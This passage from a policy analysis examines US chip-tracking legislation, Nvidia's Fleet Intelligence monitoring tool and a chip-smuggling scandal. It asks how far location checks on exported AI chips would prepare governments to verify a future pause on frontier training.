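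The June amendment does not direct officials to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States, and it lets the Secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had changed little in the final negotiations, so these drafts are probably a good guide to the law, although the exact deadlines could differ.

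### Tracking in practice

Rep. Bill Foster, a former physicist and Democratic co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff thought the act's requirements were feasible. He said they reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be fairly weak evidence.

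Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking tool. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that the announcement came a day before Huang was due to meet three House committees behind closed doors.

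The tool is a program that operators install on their servers to read data about each chip and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status.

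The new requirement closes part of that gap. But Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs. If each equals 2.5 H100s, that is about 0.6% of the 40 million H100 equivalents projected for January 2027.

Fleet Intelligence also collects more than the act would require. According to Jacobs, it records how busy each GPU is and how well the connections between chips perform. Inspectors might use this data to look for the heavy traffic between chips that training produces. However, the operator installs and manages the software, so a government that wanted to hide a training run could probably falsify the records. The tool cannot switch a chip off.

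Nvidia announced the requirement 32 days after the first report of the scandal, whereas the act would give Commerce a year to impose a similar one. Nvidia could move that quickly because the software had been on the market since May. Even under pressure from a scandal, it could not have developed a secure meter or an off-switch in a month.

### Committee work or scandal

A comparison with the previous year suggests that the scandal helped. In 2025 Sen. Jim Banks tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

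Twelve months later, Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, survived the same stage. It is arguably harsher, because it would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It may have survived because Nvidia's chief executive had by then become a liability to his own side. Scott's announcement on the day of the hearing also fits this explanation.

But support for the new bills was broad long before October. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January, although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. The committee's chairman said he had based his revisions partly on the administration's technical advice, so even then the White House was not united against the bill. Two months later the same committee passed the Chip Security Act, also with support from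 both parties. The Lobby's *H.R. 3447* counts 44 sponsors and cosponsors for that act.

It is unclear exactly when the Senate's version of the defence bill first included the three bills. On 11 November, after months of negotiation, the Korea Times described them as already part of it, but two days later Newsroom America wrote that they were still under consideration. If the Armed Services Committee added them in June, they were in the defence bill before the scandal became public, and the scandal could at most have kept negotiators from removing them.

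Other things had also changed since 2025. Republicans who rejected the bills in December would have faced a Democratic majority in January that might pass stronger ones. Nvidia had less to lose because it had stopped selling its H200 chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Scott's timing is also ambiguous, because final approvals for the defence bill tend to come in December whether or not there is a scandal.

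Most plausibly, the committees produced the text and the scandal made it harder for Nvidia and the White House to remove it. The bill's contents support this. Its sponsors had made several concessions to the industry by July 2025, "shall" had become "may" by March 2026, and the final negotiations reportedly changed little. If the scandal had shaped the text, the bill would probably have tougher deadlines or restore the "shall" that Congress had dropped. Theories of policy windows also predict roughly this outcome when specialists have already finished a measure.

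The history fits neither the calm hypothesis nor the crisis hypothesis well. In calm conditions, the bill gained support from both parties but had not become law after 17 months. The scandal may have supplied the rest of the pressure needed, but it involved spies and smugglers, and it helped a bill about smuggling. The act would require verification of where chips are, but not of whether someone is training a model on them. The scandal did not cause that limit, since Congress had dropped workload verification 15 months before it. Legislators seem to respond to a shock of this kind by choosing among the bills that are ready. After a dangerous training run, they would have found little in this bill to help them, and might have turned instead to the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a company's work.

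Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad over the internet, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November begins to restrict this. It came three weeks after the first report of the scandal and needed no new law, although officials may have started drafting it before the report.

Opponents say Congress has reacted hastily like this before. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting for the 1998 defence bill, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. He expects chip buyers to switch suppliers in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up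 from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is weaker for the Chip Security Act than for the other two bills, because the Act permits sales and only checks where the chips go.

### What the law would add to a head start

How much the act would shorten preparation for a later pause depends on what the pause has to verify. If governments only needed to know where exported chips were, most of the work could be done by December 2027. Verifying a limit on training would require secure meters or workload attestation. Those features take 18 months to develop, and the act would complete almost none of that work. Officials would gain some experience in writing specifications and dealing with tampering, but engineers would still have to design the circuits.

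The act would also cover the wrong chips for a halt on frontier training. A pause would first have to stop American laboratories that train their models largely in the United States, where none of the requirements apply. If the world's installed AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 94% of it would be less than three years old by the end of 2030. If foreign buyers took a quarter of new computing power under American rules, only a quarter of that 94%, or about 23% of the total, would carry the required checks.

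A register of chips could be more useful in a crisis than the checks. The drafts would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and current user of every exported chip they cover. Plan A and the MIRI agreement both begin with a search for the world's chips, and inspectors would find them faster with such a list. Rehman argues that Congress should make the register compulsory because a treaty might one day rely on it.

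The act could also shorten the decision delay for exported chips. If a crisis came while the Secretary's power to require stronger mechanisms was in force, Commerce would not have to wait for Congress. In the illustrative crisis, a decision after one month instead of nine would leave governments 23 months to act. Governed chips would still be 43 months late, down from 51, and China would have to decide for itself about the chips it produces.

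Foster's next proposal is closer to what a pause would need. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before each chip could connect. This sounds much like the renewable operating licence that Ansari and others describe. If he introduced it in January 2027 and it took as long as the Chip Security Act did to reach a defence bill, congressional leaders would agree to it in the summer of 2028. A 66-month programme that began then would finish in early 2034.
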